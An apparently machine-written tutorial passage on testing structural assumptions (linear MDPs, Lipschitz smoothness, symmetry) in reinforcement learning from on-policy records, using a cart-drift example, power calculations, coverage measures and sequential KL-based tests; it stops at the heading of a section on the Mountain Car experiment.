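# Testing linearity, smoothness and symmetry assumptions using only on-policy data

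## Why an agent's own data must be used to test its assumptions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program or robot learns how to act from the results of its own actions. At each step, the agent observes a state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

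The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, specify an MDP by its states, its actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and below 1, and a distribution for the starting state. "Markov" refers to a restriction: the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action alone, whatever came before. The value function of a policy is the total reward to expect from a given start, with later rewards counting for less:

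Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in state s with action a and following the policy afterwards.

On-policy data are the states, actions, rewards and next states that an agent records while following the policy being studied. Much of the theory that Jiang and Xie survey deals with a harder case, in which the records come from a different policy. On-policy data avoid that mismatch when the question concerns states and actions that occur under the policy, but problems arise when it concerns ones that don't.

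For example, a cart runs on a straight track from -10 to 10. Its position x is the state, and its actions are pushes to the left or right. The policy turns the cart round at -2 and at 6, so the visited region is the track between those points. The cart also drifts sideways by an amount that depends on its position. A sensor has recorded the drift at 800 visits spread evenly over the visited region, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The line drift = 0.1x fits the readings. Drift above 1.0 is dangerous, and the operators want to know whether the cart can safely go to 9, where the sensor has taken no readings.

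### Why a cautious agent leaves gaps

The operators could measure the drift at 9 by driving the cart there, but if the drift is 1.2, doing so would put the cart in danger. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the general dilemma as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and without further assumptions the agent cannot tell which is which. Trying an untried action and ignoring it are therefore both risky. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can make up for any error later. That is reasonable in a simulator that resets after every crash, but much less so for a surgical robot.

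An agent whose errors may be permanent has good reason to stay where it has already been. Methods for learning from fixed records often build in this caution, which is called pessimism. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives a common version, in which the agent lowers each estimated value by a penalty roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state and action appear together in the data. A pair with 100 records gets about a tenth of the penalty of a pair with one. For a pair with no records, the formula has no finite value, so in effect the agent avoids the pair and never gathers the data that would lower the penalty.

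More data of the same kind do not help. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a mediocre doctor who always uses one treatment for a certain patient. Even infinitely many records from such a policy may not reveal the best treatment. Similarly, the present 800 trips between -2 and 6 contain no readings at 9, and 800 million trips over the same range would contain none either.

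Other sources of evidence have drawbacks. A policy that explores more would take the risk that the operators are trying to assess. Somebody would have to program the drift at 9 into a simulator, and Jiang and Xie point out that accurate simulators are hard to build when patients or customers are part of the environment. Plaut and colleagues let their agent ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar states. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's while the rate of questions falls towards zero, but this requires a mentor who can be trusted at 9 and an assumption about how far advice given in one state carries over to similar ones.

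Without such help, the agent can test an assumption only against its own records. These are worth using because an assumption can fail within the range they cover. If the drift already bends between -2 and 6, the agent can detect this from its records without moving the cart any further, and there is then no case for extending a straight line to 9. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises practitioners to verify the assumptions behind a guarantee before applying it, and warns that guarantees for linear models produce misleading confidence when the features are wrong. However, Steier's proposed check uses data from a random policy, and a cart pushed at random will eventually roll past 6.

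### Linearity, smoothness and symmetry

Predicting the drift at 9 requires a structural assumption that ties it to the drift between -2 and 6. Strictly speaking, the operators need such an assumption even inside the visited region, because when states and actions are continuous, an agent leaves almost all of them unvisited, however long it learns, as Long, Li and Wu (2026) observe in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*. Between -2 and 6, though, the nearest reading is never more than about a hundredth of a unit away, while at 9 it is 3 units away.

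**Linearity** means that the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights everywhere:

f(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a).

The analyst fixes the features φ in advance, and the data determine the weights w. A feature may be curved, such as x², so a model that is linear in its weights can still fit a curve. Che defines a linear MDP as one in which every transition probability and every mean reward has this linear form. The cart example requires a weaker assumption, that the mean drift is linear in the single feature x. The weight is then 0.1, so the predicted drift at x = 9 is 0.9.

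With 800 readings, the standard error of the prediction is about 0.01, and the gap between the predicted 0.9 and the danger limit is nearly ten times as large. Random sensor error therefore adds little risk. Nearly all the danger in sending the cart to 9 comes from the possibility that the line does not continue that far.

**Smoothness** limits how fast a quantity can change:

|f(s) - f(s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

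The number L is the Lipschitz constant. Long and colleagues impose this kind of limit on rewards and a similar one on transition probabilities, measuring the change by how much probability has to move and how far. This requires no list of features, but it gives a range instead of a single figure. The cart's drift at 6 is 0.6, and 9 is 3 units away, so with L = 0.1 the drift at 9 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. With L = 0.14 the upper end would be 1.02 and the cart would have to stay away from 9, so it matters a lot where L comes from.

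The choice of distance measure also matters. Plaut and colleagues, who make a related assumption, discuss spots on an X-ray image. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped just above 3 mm, size in millimetres would be the wrong scale for judging whether the two spots were similar. Likewise, if the cart's track had a loose rail joint at 7, position along the track would be the wrong scale for comparing points on either side of the joint.

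**Symmetry** means that some transformation g of states and actions leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged:

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(gs, ga) = R(s, a).

*Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2025) gives the mirroring of a road in autonomous driving as an example. *SWAP* (2026), on parkour by four-legged robots, applies the same pair of equations to the robot's body and surroundings. For the cart, g is a reflection about the middle of the track. It swaps x with -x and left pushes with right pushes, and it reverses the drift. The assumption is then drift(-x) = -drift(x), which is called odd symmetry. Under this assumption, readings between 2 and 6 can be used to predict the drift in the unvisited stretch from -6 to -2. The drift at -4, for instance, should be -0.4. The assumption gives no prediction at 9, because the cart has visited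 neither 9 nor its mirror image, -9.

Cioba and colleagues assume the symmetry is known in advance, and *SWAP* treats it as exact. Neither assumption is safe in general. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) covers environments where a symmetry holds for some state-action pairs and fails for others. Its model gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much to rely on the symmetric version rather than the true environment. If a symmetry can break locally, a successful check near the middle of the track is weak evidence that it holds near the ends.

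### What a hypothesis test can settle

A hypothesis test compares data with what an assumption predicts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) calls the assumption being tested the test hypothesis. The analyst chooses a statistic that measures how far the data are from the prediction, then computes the P value. This is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the test hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. The analyst rejects the test hypothesis if the P value is at or below a cut-off fixed beforehand, usually 0.05.

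A test's size is the chance that it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is the chance that it rejects a false one. Power depends on how wrong the hypothesis is, so a statement of power has to specify the error the test is meant to detect.

Suppose the cart's designers wrote down a slope of 0.1 before the first run, and an analyst tests that value, assuming the drift follows a straight line through zero. With 800 visits, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.0012, and a test of size 5% rejects when the estimate differs from 0.1 by more than 0.0023. The analyst needs to detect a true slope of 0.111, because the drift at 9 would then reach 1.0. The test would detect it practically every time with 800 visits, about 86% of the time with 80 evenly spread visits, and about 16% of the time with 8. All three tests have size 5%, so the analyst can't tell from the size that the test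 on 8 visits would miss this dangerous slope five times out of six.

The calculation can also start from a chosen power and give the smallest error that the test detects with that power, called its smallest detectable violation. With 800 visits and a power of 80%, this is an error of 0.0032 in the slope.

Failing to reject an assumption therefore does not confirm it. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that no P value, however high, can count as evidence for a hypothesis, because the calculation assumes the hypothesis is true and so cannot measure how likely that is. According to Halsey, around half of research papers mistakenly report a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. If the cart's estimated slope is exactly 0.1, the P value is 1, the highest possible, whether there were 8 visits or 800.

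Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing for showing that a difference is negligible. The analyst first states how large a departure would matter. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof, because it must reject both the hypothesis that the departure exceeds the upper margin and the hypothesis that it falls below the lower one. In practice, the analyst checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margins. Tomek and colleagues offer no universal rule for setting the margins, but one of their guiding questions is what result would change a decision. For the cart, that question suggests margins of 0.011 on either side of 0.1. With 800 visits, the interval runs from 0.098 to 0.102, well inside the margins. With 8 visits, it runs from 0.081 to 0.119, which extends beyond both margins, so the data are inconclusive.

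Rejections also need careful interpretation. Greenland and colleagues stress that a P value tests all the assumptions in the calculation at once, so a small one does not show which of them failed. The cart example assumes independent errors, but real readings come from successive moments of the same trip, and a sensor that warms up slowly would push neighbouring errors in the same direction. A test could then reject linearity even when the drift is perfectly linear. Jiang and Xie note that records from one trajectory depend on each other, but adopt the standard simplification of treating them as independent.

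Even the equivalence result, the strongest one here, covers only the slope between -2 and 6. On a second track, the drift could follow 0.1x up to 6 and then climb by 0.2 per unit, reaching 1.2 at 9. The cart's 800 readings would be the same on that track, so no test on them could distinguish the two tracks. The second track's drift violates linearity and exceeds a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, but only beyond 6. If it steepens in the same way below -6, it also keeps the odd symmetry.

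## Working out what each assumption predicts inside the visited region

The cart's readings would look the same on a track that steepens beyond 6, so the analyst should first separate the part of the structural assumption that the data can contradict from the rest.

Let f be the true quantity and F the set of functions that the assumption permits, such as all straight lines through zero. The tested part is that some function g in F agrees with f at every visited state and action. The untested premise is that f also agrees with such a g everywhere else. Together they make up the full assumption. For the cart, the tested part is that a single slope describes the drift between -2 and 6, and the untested premise is that the same slope applies on the rest of the track. If the track steepens at 6, the tested part is true but the premise is false.

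Some assumptions rule out many possible readings inside the visited region, while others rule out none. The analyst can work out which are which before looking at any readings.

### Counting the restrictions from linearity

Suppose the data contain m distinct state-action pairs and the model has d features. Writing the features of each pair as a row gives a matrix Φ with m rows and d columns. Linearity requires the m true means to equal Φw for some list of weights w. If r is the rank of Φ (the number of linearly independent columns), the means can vary in only r dimensions, so they must satisfy m - r independent equations. When the d features are independent on the visited pairs, r equals d and there are m - d equations. When m is no larger than d and the rows are independent, there are none, so any set of means can be fitted exactly by some choice of weights and no test can reject linearity.

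The cart's model has one feature, x. A single nonzero position can't test the model, because a line through zero can pass through any one point. Visits to 2 and 4 give one testable restriction, that the drift at 4 is twice the drift at 2. The 800 distinct positions give 799 restrictions. With 800 independent features, the model would fit any drifts at those positions perfectly, so the fit would not be evidence of linearity. Returning to the same position reduces the noise there but adds no restriction.

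In a linear MDP, the same m - r equations must hold for the mean reward and for the probability of each possible next state. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the equations for one next state follow from those for the others. With S possible next states, this leaves (m - r) × S restrictions in total, including those on the reward.

*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) tests the transition part of this assumption on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must climb a hill. The experiment uses an 8 × 8 grid of states and 3 actions, which gives 192 state-action pairs. Evidence against linearity built up faster with 3 features than with 5 or 7. The number of restrictions explains only part of this, because going from 3 independent features to 7 lowers it only from 189 to 185 per next state. The speed also depends on how far the true probabilities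 are from the closest ones the features can produce, and using more features usually reduces that distance.

### Why features that barely vary make a weak test

Suppose the cart had taken all 800 readings between 5 and 6. Linearity would still impose 799 restrictions. The standard error of the slope would fall from 0.0012 to 0.0006, because readings far from zero determine the slope of a line through zero more precisely. But almost any smooth curve looks like a line over so short a range.

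Readings that give a precise estimate of the slope can still give a weak test of linearity. Suppose the true drift is wx + cx². A test can detect only the part of cx² that no line through zero can fit, and on average that part is about a third as large between 5 and 6 as it is between -2 and 6. Suppose also that c is such that the line fitted to the actual readings predicts 0.9 at position 9, where the true drift is 1.0. A test of size 5% detects this curvature about 90% of the time with those readings, but only about 18% of the time with 800 readings between 5 and 6.

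In the extreme case, a feature never varies in the data. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe data in which every feature vector is parallel to (0, 1), while the reward weights may be either (1, 1) or (-1, 1). The first feature is always zero in the data, so both sets of weights give the same rewards there. An action with features (1, 1) would earn 2 under the first set and 0 under the second, so even an analyst who fully accepted the untested premise could not predict that action's reward.

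### What smoothness and symmetry predict

A Lipschitz constant gives one inequality for each pair of visited points, and a single pair can refute the constant. If the designers had claimed L = 0.05, the drift could change by at most 0.4 between -2 and 6. It goes from -0.2 to 0.6, a change of 0.8. Even with one noisy reading at each end, the excess would be nearly three standard errors.

No finite set of data can refute the claim that *some* finite Lipschitz constant exists. If the readings are taken at distinct points, straight lines joining neighbouring readings fit all of them, and the steepest of those lines has a finite slope. Suppose a loose rail joint makes the drift jump by 0.5 between two readings 0.01 apart. A true jump violates every Lipschitz constant, but the readings are equally consistent with a short ramp of slope 50. Anyone who bases a safety argument on smoothness therefore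 has to state the constant. Estimating L from the readings isn't enough, because the estimate describes only the stretch they came from.

Symmetry gives an equation we can test wherever the data contain both a state-action pair and its mirror image. The cart has visited -2 to 6, whose mirror image is -6 to 2, so the overlap runs from -2 to 2 and contains about 400 readings. We can use these to check whether the drift at -1 is minus the drift at 1, and whether the drift at 0 is zero. The 400 readings between 2 and 6 have no mirror images in the data, so by themselves they carry no information about the symmetry. If the cart had stayed between 2 and 6, there would be no overlap, and any readings would be consistent with perfect symmetry.

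The overlap would shrink further if the drift also depended on the push, because a left push at 1 would have to be paired with a right push at -1. The analyst could use all 800 readings by assuming that drift = a + bx, because odd symmetry then reduces to a = 0. But rejecting a = 0 might then mean only that the drift is not a straight line.

### Which linear assumption does the safety argument use?

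In reinforcement learning, "linear" can refer to several assumptions, and an analyst can easily test the wrong one. Most of the theory covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discounting. A linear MDP has transition probabilities φ(s, a)·μ(s′) and mean rewards φ(s, a)·θ, where the feature vector φ is known and μ and θ are unknown.

Bellman completeness requires that the Bellman backup of every function linear in the features also be linear in the features. For each state and action, the backup adds the mean reward to the value that the function gives, on average, to the best action in the next state. The inherent Bellman error is the worst-case gap between such a backup and the nearest linear function. Realizability for all policies requires only that the true value function of every policy be linear in the features.

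Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that a linear MDP guarantees realizability for all policies. If V(s′) is a policy's value from the next state, then

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ + Σ φ(s, a)·μ(s′)V(s′) = φ(s, a)·[θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′)],

where the sums run over next states. The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on s or a, so Q is linear. The calculation works for any function in place of V, which is why a linear MDP is also Bellman complete.

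*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) proves that an environment can be Bellman complete, or realizable for all policies, without being a linear MDP. It also proves that neither of these weaker conditions implies the other.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, gives a small example. In one state, going up earns 1 immediately, while going down earns 0.5 immediately and 0.5 later. Both actions are worth 1 in total under every policy, so a single feature equal to 1 for both describes their values exactly, but it cannot describe their immediate rewards, which differ. A test of linear rewards would therefore correctly reject, even if the safety argument needed only linear values. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (2023)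 shows that skipping such states, where the choice of action hardly affects the total, can turn a realizable environment into a linear MDP.

Che draws the linear MDP as the intersection of Bellman completeness and realizability for all policies, but the intersection also contains MDPs that are not linear. Suppose each state has one action, the next position is 0.9x plus random noise, the reward is linear in x, and the features are 1 and x. The expected value of any linear function of the next position is linear in x, so both conditions hold. But the probability of landing near a given point is not linear in x, because it follows a bell curve centred on 0.9x. Jin and colleagues prove that transitions must be linear under a stronger condition, which requires the backup of every linear function to be linear under *every* policy, not just when the agent takes the best action next. Their result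 also assumes finitely many states, each with two actions that have different features.

Which assumption to test depends on the method behind the safety argument. Value iteration, which repeatedly backs up the value of the best next action, needs Bellman completeness. Methods that evaluate one policy at a time and then improve it need realizability, but according to Golowich and Moitra, realizability alone is not enough when the data cover only one policy well. Proofs for that case therefore usually require backups to stay linear under a class of policies. Jin and colleagues assume a linear MDP, but note that their proof needs only the expected values of certain functions of the next state to be linear. This condition is easier to test because, with infinitely many possible next states, μ has infinitely many free values and no finite sample can establish the full transition probabilities.

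The choice also determines how small a violation the test has to detect. Golowich and Moitra prove that when an agent learns from fixed data, an inherent Bellman error of ε can reduce its performance by an amount proportional to √ε, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Reducing this loss tenfold then requires an error a hundred times smaller. If the agent keeps gathering data, the loss can be proportional to ε instead.

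*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) treats completeness as a matter of degree, using a number from 0 to 1 to measure how quickly it breaks down away from the true value function. Che points out that adding features can never break realizability but can break Bellman completeness, because the features must also be able to represent the backup of each new function. An analyst who adds features after a rejection must therefore test completeness again.

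A safety argument can also limit where its assumption has to hold. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) compares assuming realizability over all states with assuming it only over states that some policy can reach. The restricted version is more plausible in robotics, where reachable states form complicated shapes. It leaves less of the assumption untested, but some remains untested because the cart can reach 9 and has never been there.

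### What one policy's records leave out

The cart's policy always pushes left at position 6, so the records contain no right pushes there. To reach 9 from 6, the cart would first have to push right. The records do contain right pushes at lower positions, and a linear model with a feature for the push would predict the same effect at 6. That prediction already relies on the untested premise, even though the cart has visited position 6 many times.

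Untried actions affect the three linear assumptions differently. The analyst can check the restrictions of a linear MDP directly on the recorded state-action pairs, because each recorded step shows a reward and a next state. For Bellman completeness, the analyst can pick any linear function and calculate its backup from the same steps, but only for the recorded pairs. This works even if the policy never chooses the best action in the next state, because the features of every action are known. Realizability for all policies is the hardest to check, even though it is logically weaker than a linear MDP, because the returns from one policy give information about only one value function.

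Assuming realizability for a single policy is often not enough. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a proof that if only the policy under evaluation has a realizable value function, the number of records needed to evaluate it from another policy's data can grow exponentially with H. If the value functions of all policies are linear, the number of records their own method needs grows only polynomially, roughly as C⁵H⁷d³/ε² for an error of ε. No policy may reach any state-action pair more than C times as often as the data-gathering policy does. If the data-gathering policy always takes the same action in some state, C is infinite, because another policy could take an action there that the data never contain. The Mountain Car experiment avoided this by choosing actions at random, which is safe enough in a simulator.

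### Measuring coverage

Coverage matters even when linearity is known to hold. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) constructs two linear MDPs and proves that learning a good policy from a fixed dataset is at least as hard as identifying which MDP produced the data. If the dataset rarely includes the steps on which the two MDPs differ, no algorithm does well on both.

Visit counts are the simplest measure of coverage, and they rely on no structural assumption. If the analyst divides the track into sections one unit long, 8 of them contain about 100 readings each and the other 12 contain none. The analyst should count each action separately, because combined counts would hide the fact that the data contain no right push at 6.

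Counts become useless when there are so many states that most are visited at most once, and the usual alternative is to measure coverage through features. Che's condition uses the average of φφᵀ over the data, a d × d matrix called the feature covariance. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, and a value of zero means that some combination of features never appears. Eigenvalues depend on the features' units, so the analyst should first put the features on a common scale.

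A leverage score measures coverage in one direction. The score for a feature vector φ is φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ, where Φ now has a row for every record and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. Jin and colleagues interpret 1 divided by this score as the effective number of samples in the direction of φ. At position 9 the cart's score is 81/7467, or about 0.011, so the 800 readings are equivalent to about 92 readings taken at 9.

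That figure looks reassuring, but it takes the untested premise for granted. The formula gives 92 effective readings at a place with no readings because it assumes that the line continues. A useful precaution is to repeat the calculation with a feature that the model might be missing:

| 800 readings taken between | Effective readings at 9, feature x | Effective readings at 9, features x and x² |
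|---|---|---|
| -2 and 6 | 92 | 9 |
| 5 and 6 | 300 | 2 |

When x is the only term in the model, the narrow stretch seems to give better coverage. Adding a term for curvature gives the wider stretch better coverage, which is consistent with the power of the two tests.

Data can also cover a policy's average features without covering each action it takes. Golowich and Moitra measure how well the data cover a policy's *average* feature vector. In their example with data only along (0, 1), a policy that picks evenly between actions with features (1, 1) and (-1, 1) has an average of (0, 1), so it counts as well covered. Its mean reward is known to be 1, but one action could earn 0 and the other 2. This coverage is enough for a guarantee about average reward, but not for a danger limit that applies at every step.

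Effective sample size measures how informative data gathered under an old policy are about a new one. Each record gets a weight w, equal to how often the new policy would produce that state and action divided by how often the old policy did. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². If the two policies are the same, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of records.

Steier combines these measures in a "coverage gate", a check to run before using a new policy learned from fixed data. The gate estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell the records apart from simulated runs of the new policy, and it caps very large weights. The data pass if, at every step of the task, the effective sample size is at least 200, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. Otherwise the gate returns a warning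 or a recommendation against using the policy.

Steier illustrates the gate with a 10 × 10 grid and tasks of 30 steps:

| Measure | Threshold | 5,000 random episodes | After 200 targeted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of weights | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of leverage | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The targeted episodes followed the new policy, with occasional random actions, near places with weak coverage. They turned a failure on every measure into a pass. An agent restricted to its existing data could not have gathered them.

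Steier calls the thresholds "practical defaults", recommends stricter ones when more is at stake, and lists rigorous error rates for such a gate as an open problem. The survey comes with no code or data, and its example is best read as an illustration. For the 95th percentile to be 0.81, at least 250 of the 5,000 records at some step would have to be the only record of their state and action. But with the usual four moves the grid has 400 state-action pairs, and if the episodes are independent, at most about 150 of those pairs would have exactly one record.

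The gate can also pass data that miss most of the places a new policy would take the cart. Suppose the new policy would spend 90% of its time beyond 6, where there are no readings, and the rest spread evenly between -2 and 6. Every recorded position then has a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, so it is 800. No weight exceeds 30, and no recorded position has a leverage above 0.005, so the data pass on every measure. The analyst can catch this problem by checking whether the weights average about 1, or by counting how often the new policy would enter sections of track with no readings.

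Good coverage, then, makes the tested part of an assumption easier to check, but the untested premise remains:

| Assumption | Observable consequence | Untested premise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear in d independent features | The means at m visited pairs satisfy m - d equations, or none if m is at most d | The same weights apply at unvisited pairs |
| Linear MDP | The same equations hold for the mean reward and for the probability of each next state | The same θ and μ apply at unvisited pairs, including untried actions |
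| Bellman completeness | Backups of the linear functions tried are linear at visited pairs | They stay linear at unvisited pairs, and so do the backups of all other linear functions |
| Realizability for all policies | The recorded policy's value function is linear at visited pairs | It is linear elsewhere too, and so is every other policy's value function |
| Stated Lipschitz constant L | No two visited points differ by more than L times their distance | L also holds between the readings and outside the visited region |
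| Some finite Lipschitz constant | None | The whole assumption |
| Symmetry | Pairs in the overlap behave like their images | Pairs outside the overlap do so too |

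## Testing whether the dynamics are linear

For a prediction at 9, the most worrying failure of linearity is a gentle curve, because it can stay close to a straight line between -2 and 6 and still be far from it at 9. Ordinary regression gives a simple test for such a curve.

### A regression test for curvature

The analyst fits two models to the cart's 800 readings by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors:

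drift = a + bx

drift = a + bx + cx²

Including the constant a prevents a fixed sensor offset from being mistaken for curvature. If the dynamics are linear, c is zero, so the analyst rejects linearity when the estimate of c is too far from zero.

The precision of that estimate depends on how well a straight line can imitate x². Let u = x - 2 be the distance from the middle of the visited region, so that x² = u² + 4u + 4. A line can reproduce everything here except u², and the closest line to u² is just its average, 16/3. The remainder, u² - 16/3, has a mean square of about 22.8 over the visited region. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

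0.1 / √(800 × 22.8) ≈ 0.00074.

A test of size 5% rejects when the estimate of c is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true c must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. The smallest violation the test can detect with this power is therefore a coefficient of about 0.0021.

At position 9, a term of 0.0021x² equals 0.17. The fitted line's slope accounts for about 0.08 of this, so the true drift is about 0.09 above the prediction. If the line predicts 0.9, the true drift is about 0.99, just under the danger limit of 1.0. Between -2 and 6, the same curve is never more than about 0.022 from the line. That is about a fifth of the typical error in one reading, so the test needs hundreds of readings to detect it.

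Regression software will also report a 95% confidence interval for the drift at 9, which is about 0.9 plus or minus 0.02. A curve that the test misses one time in five would put the drift more than four times as far from 0.9 as that. The software has made no mistake, but its interval allows only for random sensor error and, like the leverage score, takes for granted that the line continues to 9. The analyst can see how much this matters by adding higher powers of x to the model. Suppose that every fit still predicts 0.9 at 9:

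| Highest power of x in the model | 95% interval at 2 | 95% interval at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | ± 0.007 | ± 0.02 |
| x² | ± 0.010 | ± 0.07 |
| x³ | ± 0.010 | ± 0.21 |
| x⁴ | ± 0.013 | ± 0.66 |

The choice of model has little effect in the middle of the visited region, but at 9 it matters more than any other factor. Once the model includes x³, the interval at 9 extends past the danger limit. The readings are not enough to determine which row to use, because a small coefficient on x³ or x⁴ is consistent with all of them.

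The test for x² also rarely detects some other shapes. With evenly spread readings, it rejects linearity little more often for a purely cubic bend (one that is equal in size and opposite in sign on either side of the middle of the visited region) than for a true line. A separate test for x³ could detect such a bend, but only a bend that adds at least 0.28 to the drift at 9 would be detected with 80% power. Fitting the model in one region and checking it in another, which a later section covers, can detect more shapes.

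### Testing a whole table of transition probabilities

The regression tests a single mean, but a linear MDP requires the probability of every possible next state to be linear in the features. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, the source of the Mountain Car experiment, gives a test of this stronger condition for environments with finitely many states. The test is sequential, so the analyst can run it as data arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

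When an agent follows a fixed policy, its state-action pairs form a Markov chain: the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the current one. From the pair (s, a), the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the policy then picks the next action with a known probability. If the MDP is linear, the table of transition probabilities between pairs is a product of three matrices,

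P = Φ μᵀ Π,

where Φ holds the features and Π holds the policy's action probabilities. The analyst knows both of these, so only μ is free. The null set, which contains every table consistent with the test hypothesis, consists of all the transition tables that some μ can produce, subject to a limit on the size of μ's entries.

Suppose the features of pair C are the average of those of pairs A and B. Linearity then requires C's next-state probabilities to be the average of A's and B's. If A leads to a certain state 80% of the time and B leads to it 20% of the time, C must lead to it 50% of the time. If the records show 70% for C, that is evidence against linearity.

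The test measures such evidence with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions q and p, this is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), with natural logarithms. It is zero if they are the same and grows as p becomes a worse description of data from q. The test statistic adds up the divergences over all pairs x:

L = min Σ Nₓ × KL(observed frequencies after x, P(x, ·)),

where Nₓ is the number of visits to x and the minimum is over all tables P in the null set. In the example, the divergence between 70% and 50% is 0.08. If many visits to A and B have already fixed their probabilities, each visit to C adds about 0.08 to L. The null set is convex, which allows standard optimisation software to find the minimum.

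Even if the MDP is linear, the observed frequencies differ a little from every linear table by chance, so L is almost never zero. The test rejects only when L reaches a boundary that allows for this:

log(1/α) + (m - 1) Σ log(e(1 + Nₓ/(m - 1))).

Here α is the size of the test and m is the number of state-action pairs. The second term grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. If the MDP is not linear, L grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds the boundary.

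### Why the analyst can check at every step

An ordinary test no longer guarantees its stated false positive rate if the analyst keeps checking the result as data come in. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at least once is about 19%, and rejection becomes practically certain if the checks never end.

Sequential tests avoid this by treating evidence as winnings from a fair bet. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does so for a single transition probability. Suppose the hypothesis being tested is that this probability is 0.5, and the estimate from the records so far is 0.8. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the transition happens and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it doesn't. When the true probability is 0.5, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so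 the analyst can't expect to gain. This works only if the estimate of 0.8 comes from earlier records, because using the current outcome could push the average multiplier above 1 even when the hypothesis is true.

A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 0.05, a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The analyst can therefore check after every step and reject the first time the stake reaches 20.

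The linearity test applies the same idea to every pair at once. It spreads the initial stake evenly over all possible next-step distributions for each pair, then multiplies the results across pairs. If the true table is in the null set, L can't exceed the divergence calculated with that table, because L is the minimum over the set. So L can reach the boundary only if the stake has reached 1/α, which happens with probability at most α.

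This test gives an answer only if it stops. If L stays below the boundary for a year, the analyst still can't conclude that the MDP is linear. The same work shows how to add a second test, run in parallel, that can accept linearity, but its proof requires the alternatives to form a closed set separate from the linear tables. The set of all nonlinear tables doesn't meet this condition, because some are arbitrarily close to linear. The analyst therefore first has to choose a margin around the linear tables, as in an equivalence test.

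### How long the test takes

When the true table Q is not linear, the expected number of steps before rejection is roughly

log(1/α) / D, where D = min Σ πₓ × KL(Q(x, ·), P(x, ·)).

In this formula, πₓ is the long-run share of steps that the policy spends at pair x, and the minimum is again over the null set. A violation therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy visits the pair where it occurs. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* proves that, as α approaches zero, no test can beat this rate if it keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below α and is sure to reject a false null eventually. It also proves that its test achieves the rate.

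At an ordinary size such as 5%, the formula can greatly underestimate the time to rejection because it leaves out the second term of the boundary. Under the formula, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 should double the time, because it doubles log(1/α). In simulations with 64 states, the average time rose only 21%, from 2,370 steps to 2,865. The number of states mattered much more. At α = 0.05, the test took an average of 666 steps with 32 states, 2,517 with 64 and 9,701 with 128, so each doubling of the number of states roughly quadrupled the time.

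The boundary also seems to be higher than necessary. In another simulation, with five states and a true test hypothesis, the test made no false rejections in 100 runs at α = 0.05, and the estimated chance of a false rejection was around 10⁻³⁰. An analyst would usually accept a higher chance of false rejection to get a faster test.

### The Mountain Car experiment

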